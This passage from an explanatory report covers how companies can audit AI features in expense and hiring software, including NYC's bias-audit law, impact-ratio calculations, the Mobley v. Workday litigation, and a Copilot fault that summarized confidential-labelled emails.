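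The company can review fewer claims if it has some idea where to look. Suppose the vendor supplies the scores, and 30 of the 50 bad claims are among the 1,000 paid claims that scored closest to the threshold. A random sample of 100 of those 1,000 would have a 95% chance of including a bad claim. The company would need to sample 580 claims from all those paid to have the same chance. But a sample drawn only from near the threshold would miss bad claims that the model scored as perfectly safe, so part of the sample should be drawn at random from all paid claims.

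The same method works for hiring, although there is no receipt to check the ranking against. A company could mix 50 of the 370 unread CVs with the top 30 and ask two recruiters to judge them all without seeing the ranks. If the recruiters would interview five of the 50, the unread pile probably contains about 37 people worth interviewing, more than the 30 whose CVs the recruiter read.

### Comparing results with the feature on and off

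Sampling measures how often the software is wrong, but the difference the software makes also depends on what people would have done without it. If a feature can be turned off, the company can disable it for a randomly chosen half of its cases and compare the two halves over the same weeks. Comparing March with the feature to April without it is easier but less reliable, because a trade fair in April, for example, may produce hundreds of foreign receipts.

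The company in this hypothetical example can't turn off the flag, but it can copy the flagged claims, remove the marks, mix in some unflagged claims and ask a second approver to judge the receipts. In the earlier example, the approver relied too much on the flags, and 30 employees were denied reimbursement because their claims were flagged. The company could find those 30 only through a comparison like this.

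A comparison with random checks can also favor the feature. Reviewing the 300 flagged claims finds 150 violations, whereas reviewing 300 claims picked at random from all 10,000 would find about six. A finance head who learned only that half the flags were wrong might drop the feature and catch far fewer bad claims for the same work.

### Test cases with known answers

A company can also test a tool with cases whose answers it already knows. Its staff could write 20 expense claims that reuse an old receipt, 20 that pass off a family dinner as a client dinner, and 20 that are proper. If the model flags 19 of the reused receipts, four of the dinners and one proper claim, the company knows it has to check for false client dinners itself. To test a CV ranking, staff could submit the same CV several times, changing only the name or the graduation year, and see whether its rank changes.

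Test cases show how the model handles each kind of claim, but not how common each kind is, so the company cannot use them to estimate how many violations are missed in a month. They also cover only the tricks their writers thought of. Test claims in the live program may trigger real payments. The vendor's test environment avoids this but may run a different version of the model. Some models, especially language models, can give different answers to the same input, so each case needs several runs.

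### Counting overrides

Many programs log both the software's recommendation and the person's decision, so the override rate is the easiest figure to obtain. It is also easy to misread. If approvers override 2% of the flags, the model may be excellent, or the approvers may be refusing whatever it flags. In one of the experiments on explanations, people left about 60% of wrong advice uncorrected. Half of the 300 flags are wrong, so approvers who also missed 60% of the errors, and who accepted every correct flag, would override 60 flags, or 20%. A manager who saw that rate might conclude that the model was right 80% of the time.

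The override rate is useful when the company can compare it with a second review of the same claims by someone who does not see the flags. Comparing approvers also helps. If one overrides 45% of flags and another overrides 3% of similar ones, the second is probably not opening the receipts.

### Repeating the audit after an update

Audit results apply only to the version of the model that the company tested. A company can keep a fixed set of old claims, for example 200 that two people have checked, and run it again after every vendor update. It has to compare the results claim by claim, because two versions can have similar totals but make different errors. If the old version flagged 75 of the 100 bad claims in the set and the new one flags 74, the new version may have missed 20 that the old one caught and found 19 others.

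Running the test set every month is safer than waiting for the vendor to announce a new model. The company should also replace some of the claims from time to time, because a vendor that trains on its customers' data may have included the test set, which would make the new version look better than it is.

### New York City's bias audit

All these checks are voluntary for most employers, but New York City requires a bias audit for hiring tools. A bias audit tests whether a tool's outcomes differ between groups of people. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. The auditor must not have worked on the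 tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed it by rule to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other criterion, or allows to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. A recruiter who reads only the thirty top-ranked CVs would find it hard to argue that the ranking doesn't outweigh the other criteria.

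At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify candidates and employees who live in the city that it will do so and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must let them request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but according to Wright and colleagues, the employer need not provide an alternative unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. People can also ask in writing what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

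A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost $500 to $1,500. Each day of use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, far less than a discrimination case can cost.

### Working out an impact ratio

Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool advances 75 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 25% and 15%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the women's ratio is 15/25, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The tool would have had to advance 40 women to reach 0.8.

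The guideline is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. The ratio might be low because more of the men hold a license that the job requires, and a ratio of 0.9 does not prove that a tool is fair. The number of applicants also matters. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this wide among 500 applicants would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. If only 20 men and 20 women had applied, and five men and three women had advanced, the ratio would also be 0.6, but it would be weak evidence of unequal treatment.

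In the city's own worked example, seven of 17 Native American women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been about 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures, but it often leaves the smallest groups without a published result.

For tools that score people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose the 400 CVs in the hiring example came from 200 men and 200 women, and 104 men and 96 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.92. But the recruiter reads only the top thirty, and if those are 21 men and nine women, the ratio among the CVs the recruiter reads is 0.43.

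The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, separately and in combination. It does not cover disability, pregnancy or age, although age is the basis of a prominent lawsuit against Workday over its screening tools. A tool could therefore pass every required calculation even if it ranked all applicants over fifty last.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so the audit has no passing score. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and may keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, so the published ratio could help someone sue. Federal enforcement may have become less of a threat. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June memo arguing that federal action against unintentional disparities contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination.

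### Relying on other employers' data

Many employers have too few applicants for a meaningful audit, so the city lets employers with the same tool rely on one audit of their pooled records. Each employer that has already used the tool must give the auditor its own records. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test data instead.

Pooling data from several employers makes the figures more stable but can hide a single employer's problem. Suppose the employer with the 0.6 ratio pools its data with others that use the same tool. The others advanced 425 of 1,700 men and 450 of 1,800 women, or 25% of each. In the pool, 500 of 2,000 men and 480 of 2,000 women advanced, so the ratio is 0.96. The first employer could publish 0.96 on its website even though its own ratio is 0.6. Employers using the same tool could easily have such different ratios,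 because they can set different thresholds or use it for different jobs.

### What job seekers could find in 2023

Wright and colleagues ran the best-known early check of compliance. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell University graduates. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, about four months after the city began to enforce the law, 155 students searched for each employer's bias audit and notice. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer, searching its website and its pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed as an applicant might.

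The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City. Students who found nothing had clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Some audits were in a website's footer and others in a list of answers for applicants. The students also confused the audits and notices with pay audits and privacy notices.

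The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent to applicants by email. The sample also leaned toward professional jobs. The figures are three years old, so they do not measure current compliance.

The students' search for notices in 2023 did not measure non-compliance either. An employer for which they found no notice might not use any automated tool, or might use one that the law does not cover because recruiters give other criteria at least as much weight. It might have notified applicants by email, or posted the notice on a page the students missed. Or it might have broken the law, through ignorance or on purpose. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, and Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". Nobody can calculate what share of employers comply without knowing how many the law covers.

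The researchers then emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said that the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. The other had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to avoid the requirements, so its applicants for those jobs now go through a process that no law requires anyone to test for bias.

Publishing a low ratio brings no penalty under the city's law, but the ratio could be evidence in a discrimination case, so an employer's lawyer may consider it safer to risk the fine for not publishing. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, which is consistent with employers withholding bad results but also with most tools being fair.

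Starting October 1, 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test even though they don't have to publish the results.

### What the published audits contain

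*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every bias audit the team could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, a rights group, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only 31 organizations had posted them, including about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier figures disappeared. The law requires an audit every year, but the team found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

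At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the much lower figure from the earlier study, since each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for it to be counted. All of the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, rather than sex alone.

Three quarters of the reports used real applicants' data and 16% used test data, which varied widely in quality. One audit filled in the scores with a random number generator, so its ratios did not measure how the tool treated applicants. Another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

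Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor had to leave out some applicants because their race or sex was unknown. Leaving people out can change the ratio substantially. Suppose that another 100 people of unknown sex had applied in the example with the 0.6 ratio. If they were all women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 30 of 300, and the ratio would fall to 0.4. If all 100 women advanced instead, the women's rate would be 130 of 300, which is 1.7 times the men's.

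Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown race or sex. Under the worst assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, so the missing data isn't necessarily the fault of the employer or the auditor, but a ratio based on a minority of applicants deserves little confidence.

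Some companies presented audit results as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening was free of "any biases", but the audit's public version did not state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, found the enforcement system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 help line with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached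 the department that enforces the law. The help line told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

A working help line might not have produced many more complaints, because applicants who received no notice would not know there was a tool to complain about.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and whether the employer had posted the results. The department had not used its own procedure for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help.

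All 32 companies in the department's review were on the list because researchers had found their published audits, so the review could not detect an employer that had published nothing. The department could reach such employers by picking employers at random and asking each which software it uses to screen applicants and how much weight it gives the output. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but by Timko and Schmidt's account, the Comptroller found that it had this power but rarely used it.

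The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence means little, because the department had hardly looked for any. Limited resources are a stronger argument, because checking one employer properly would require staff to learn how its recruiters actually use a score, and the employer may describe that use in whatever way keeps it outside the law's scope.

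The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations that the Comptroller had found. Employers that published nothing therefore face little more risk of enforcement than before. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consulting firm that conducts many of these bias audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement, though their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

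The city has since given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November 17 warning to clients, describes a more aggressive agency in the first ten months under Commissioner Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. The department has a new research and analytics division, and Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools now. But most of the recent initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, and the Washington Legal Foundation's August account of the law describes no enforcement against hiring tools since the Comptroller's audit. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

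### The UK's audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited several developers and providers of AI software for finding, screening and selecting job candidates, with the companies' agreement. The auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to the National Law Review. The ICO (2024) reports that the companies accepted all the recommendations at least in part.

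With inside access, the auditors could examine what an impact ratio does not show. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) covers how much personal data the tools collected, how companies used the data to train and test models, and how they addressed accuracy and bias. The auditors found that some companies collected data they did not need and had not tested accuracy properly. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), some tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics.

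A New York bias audit might not detect such a filter if only a few recruiters used it, because their applicants would make up a small part of the pooled data. Guessing gender or ethnicity is more ambiguous, because a vendor could do it to test for bias when applicants have not given their details. That would address the main gap in the New York audits, but names are an unreliable guide, and applicants would not know that the software had assigned them an ethnicity.

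Vendors with serious faults had less reason to volunteer for the UK audits, so the companies audited may have been better than average. The total of 296 recommendations does not show how many applicants the faults affected. The ICO also left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*, so the audits did not test the CV summaries that language models now write.

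The ICO also published questions for organizations to ask before they buy a recruitment tool. An employer can ask its vendor these questions again after every update, because the audits ended in May 2024 and the vendor may have replaced the models several times since.

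## Court cases and incidents

Outside researchers can only ask an employer about its software, but a court can order a company to hand over records. Even so, the best-known American lawsuit over embedded hiring features is almost four years old, and the court has not yet established whether the software scored most of the people suing. Much of what the public knows about the case comes from allegations, which a judge assumes to be true when deciding early on whether a case can proceed.

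### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, and he holds a finance degree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his account. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and he was rejected every time. He usually clicked on an advertisement on a site such as LinkedIn, which took him to a Workday page within the employer's website, where he created an account and uploaded his CV. He applied to Unum, an insurer, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

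The early case centers on Candidate Skills Match, a feature that extracts skills from the job posting and the application and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Customers can turn it on or off. An employer that turns it on can see the rating, but Mobley could only guess that software had evaluated him, based on the number of rejections and the hours they arrived.

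A quick rejection is weak evidence that a model made the decision. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, points out that it may only reflect a fixed rule set by the employer, such as a "knockout" criterion requiring a license. In the case itself, Judge Rita Lin had to decide only whether the rejections plausibly suggested automation at that stage, and she accepted that they did.

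### Whether the vendor can be liable

Workday first argued that laws about employers do not apply to it because it sells software and does not hire anyone for its customers. Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any theory that would make Workday liable, but she let Mobley try again. In July 2024 she accepted one of his theories.

She rejected the idea that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are an employer's traditional functions. If customers handed those functions to Workday's software, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be liable as their agent.

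Workday replied that this wording only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical vendor whose tool has a feature, hidden from the employer, that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

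The theory does not cover a vendor whose software merely applies criteria that the employer chose, because such a vendor is no more an agent than the maker of a spreadsheet. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their features as tools that simply follow customers' instructions, even while they stress in their marketing how much the AI contributes.

Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claim was disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. Workday denied the allegations.

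### Who belongs in the group

On May 16, 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action, a lawsuit that others can join by opting in. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the result either reached the employer or was an automatic rejection.

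Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard a low bar. The approval's only direct effect was that the court would notify possible members. Lin did not find that the software discriminated, and Workday could later ask her to break up the group.

Workday argued that the group had no members because its software never recommends anyone. Lin responded by quoting Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". She thought a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, but left the two sides to work out whether a "fair" or "good" rating did. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. The 1.1 billion included applications in which AI played no part, and Lin held that the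 scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice of the case.

### The acquired features

Workday bought HiredScore in April 2024, fourteen months after Mobley sued. HiredScore had two AI features: Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which suggests current employees or past applicants for open jobs. Workday wanted to exclude people assessed only by these features from the case. It said HiredScore was a separate product that ran on its own platform and scored applications differently.

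Lin disagreed on July 29, 2025. The People Space's *Workday ordered to reveal AI hiring clients* explains that she defined the group by what the AI did to an application, regardless of the product's name, and noted that Workday had since integrated HiredScore. She left the differences between the algorithms for a later stage. Workday had to propose a timeline for identifying its customers by August 20, according to a correction by HR Dive, though PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* reports that the customer list itself was due that day. An employer could now be on the list because its HR vendor had bought another company, even if the employer had never heard of Mobley's lawsuit.

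The court then had to find the applicants. Mobley's side proposed showing people a list of every employer that had used Workday, so they could pick out the ones they had applied to. Workday objected that this would harm its customers and its competitive position. According to HR Dive, Lin instead had Workday give an outside administrator a list of employers that had enabled the AI features, and the administrator would check whether each person qualified. This protected the employers, including those that had done nothing wrong, but applicants did not see which employers had turned the features on, information that a notice law would give them.

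On December 2, 2025, Lin approved the plan for notifying people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism* directed rejected applicants aged 40 and over, some of whom had applied five years earlier, to the case website, where they could read the notice and file a consent form.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had taken that view. Lin rejected the argument on March 6, 2026, partly because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, has long read the law to cover applicants. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on", since the age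 claims continued.

The same order dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma because she had not explained how the software could disadvantage her. The plaintiffs then alleged that the tools take in employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment, which often accompany illness (HR Dive, 2026). On June 22 Lin let this claim proceed. She also allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) warn in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that vendors based in California may therefore be subject to California law even when the applicant lives in another state.

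A ruling on evidence matters more to anyone trying to check a hidden feature. On May 29, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' requests for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' data on applicants, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

Workday's bias tests were privileged, meaning that they counted as confidential legal advice, because its lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was to advise the company, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Workday's public "AI Fact Sheet" stated that the company tests for bias, but this did not oblige it to disclose the tests. A vendor can thus advertise that it tests its tools while keeping the results from the people the tools assess. The privilege has a sensible purpose, since a company that expected to hand every bad result to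 its opponents might not test at all. But a customer who reads a fact sheet like Workday's should ask to see the figures.

Workday stores the applicants' data, but its customers own it. The contract allows Workday to produce a customer's data under a court order, and in 2025 Lin had thought Workday could probably get the data it needed to notify people. Beeler held that the clause did not give Workday legal control of the data, because Workday could not demand it whenever it liked. The plaintiffs had also sent demands to employers, some of which replied that Workday was the one to ask. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

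Beeler did order Workday to produce the reports it files with the government on its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so those reports may show whether it knew of differences between groups.

### Workday's defense and the latest filings

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to approve class actions as well, which include people automatically unless they leave, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

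Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge its role only one job at a time. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. It also argues that there is "no evidence" that the AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. In their statements, the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

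Workday's strongest point is that roughly four fifths of those employers had none of the features turned on. Many applicants who blamed Workday's AI for a particular rejection were therefore probably wrong.

The comparison does not show that the features are fair. Most applications fail wherever people send them, so applicants would receive many rejections with a biased feature or with none. Bias would show up in the impact ratio between older and younger applicants, which nobody can calculate without knowing the applicants' ages.

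The data the plaintiffs obtained does not include ages. Workday points out that their expert therefore did not analyze age, and that the expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. If Lin breaks up the group, the age claims may fail as a group without anyone having measured whether the software treats older people worse.

Workday told HR Dive that its AI tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" race, age or disability. This may well be true, but it would not settle a claim of disparate impact. Lin had suggested that the two sides estimate applicants' ages from details such as their graduation years. A model that reads the same CVs could use those details too, even if nobody told it to look for age. Whether Workday's features do so has not yet been settled in the case.

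### The suit against Eightfold AI

Eightfold AI, another company that sells software for assessing applicants, was sued in California in January 2026. The plaintiffs claim that its scores are consumer reports, the legal category that includes credit reports and background checks. Their case does not depend on proving bias.

According to HR Dive, the complaint alleges that Eightfold built reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, gathered personal information from unverified outside sources, and ranked people by their "likelihood of success". Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data that applicants submit or its customers provide. HR Dive reported in March that the case was ongoing.

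If the plaintiffs are right, applicants already have rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. An employer that wants a consumer report on an applicant must tell the applicant in writing and get permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give that person a copy, and the person can dispute errors with the company that compiled it. If a model ranked an applicant low because the report listed a job they never held, the applicant could find the mistake and have it corrected.

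The outcome probably depends on where the data come from. The act covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A vendor that adds facts from outside sources to an application looks much like a background-check company, but one that only compares a job description with the CV an applicant sent to that employer can argue that it is supplying the employer with a tool. On that view, the act would be harder to apply to Candidate Skills Match, as Workday describes it, than to the reports alleged in the Eightfold complaint.

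The theory appeals to applicants because one person could prove that a company compiled a report and did not show it to them, whereas Mobley's side needs thousands of scores, the applicants' ages and an expert to prove its claim. But the act would not require anyone to test the scores for bias, so an applicant could receive an accurate report from a system that ranks older people lower.

### The Nanterre order

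In France, employees' representatives have challenged workplace AI. Employers with at least fifty employees must consult their works council, an elected staff body, before introducing new technology. On February 14, 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's AI tools until the company had finished consulting its council.

Management had presented the project to the council, and the dispute was about timing. The company had started using the tools while the consultation was still open, and argued that this was only a pilot. The judge held that employees were already using the tools, so the company had begun to introduce them. The judge did not rule on whether the tools worked well or harmed anyone.

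If use by some employees is enough to count as introducing a technology, a vendor's update that turns on an AI feature by default could put an employer in breach before management notices the feature. The employer could argue that a small addition to an existing program is not a new technology, but that argument is more plausible for a grammar suggestion than for a score for each employee's expense claims.

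German works councils have a stronger right, because employers need their agreement to use technical systems that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, whether or not the systems contain AI. A model that uses an employee's past claims to judge new ones would probably need this agreement even if it arrived through an update. Rulings in either country on AI that came through an update are hard to find, perhaps because councils cannot object to features they have not been told about.

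### The Copilot email fault

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can label an email "confidential" and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing it. In January 2026 Microsoft found that Copilot Chat was summarizing such emails anyway because a coding error let it read labeled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders.

Microsoft logged the fault on January 21 and began to release a fix in early February. Customers' administrators learned of it from a service alert in their Microsoft console, and most other people learned of it from press reports in mid-February. Microsoft did not announce how many customers the fault had affected.

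Microsoft argued that nobody had gained access to information they were not already allowed to see. The summaries went to people whose own mailboxes contained the emails, so this was a much smaller problem than a leak to strangers. But the customers had set a policy that the model should not read those emails for anyone. For example, a law firm may have promised a client that no AI will process a draft settlement, even if its lawyers are entitled to read it.

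An affected company's settings would have looked correct throughout. Even if an administrator had checked the policy, an inventory entry stating that Copilot could not read confidential email would have been wrong. Staff could have caught the error by putting a labeled email in every folder and asking Copilot to summarize each one, but a test of the inbox alone would have missed it.

### Why expense software is missing from the record

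Well-documented lawsuits or incidents involving AI in expense or procurement software are hard to find. The closest match is the fraud tool that helped delay legitimate unemployment claims in California. The delays became public because they affected an enormous number of people, many of whom urgently needed the money.

Expense and procurement errors are unlikely to surface in the same way. In the invented expense company, an employee who loses $250 on a valid hotel bill will complain to the approver or give up, and no lawyer would take the case. The approver thinks a fixed rule produced the flag, so they would not report a faulty model. A supplier that loses a contract because of an outdated risk score usually hears only that another bid won. The lack of court cases is therefore very weak evidence that these features work well.

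Hiring cases come to light in a similarly selective way. Mobley sued after more than 100 rejections, some in the middle of the night, and an applicant whom a model wrongly ranks low once or twice would have no such pattern to notice. The Copilot fault became public because Microsoft investigated its own product and sent out an alert. Both cases give useful detail about how a feature works and who could see it working, but they cannot be used to estimate how many other features go wrong.

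The 15,000 people who joined Mobley's case against Workday are people over forty who heard about the lawsuit, thought they qualified and filled in a form, so even this figure doesn't show how many people Workday's AI scored. If Workday is right, some of them applied only to employers that had the AI features turned off. Other applicants whom the AI rated "low" have probably never heard of the case.
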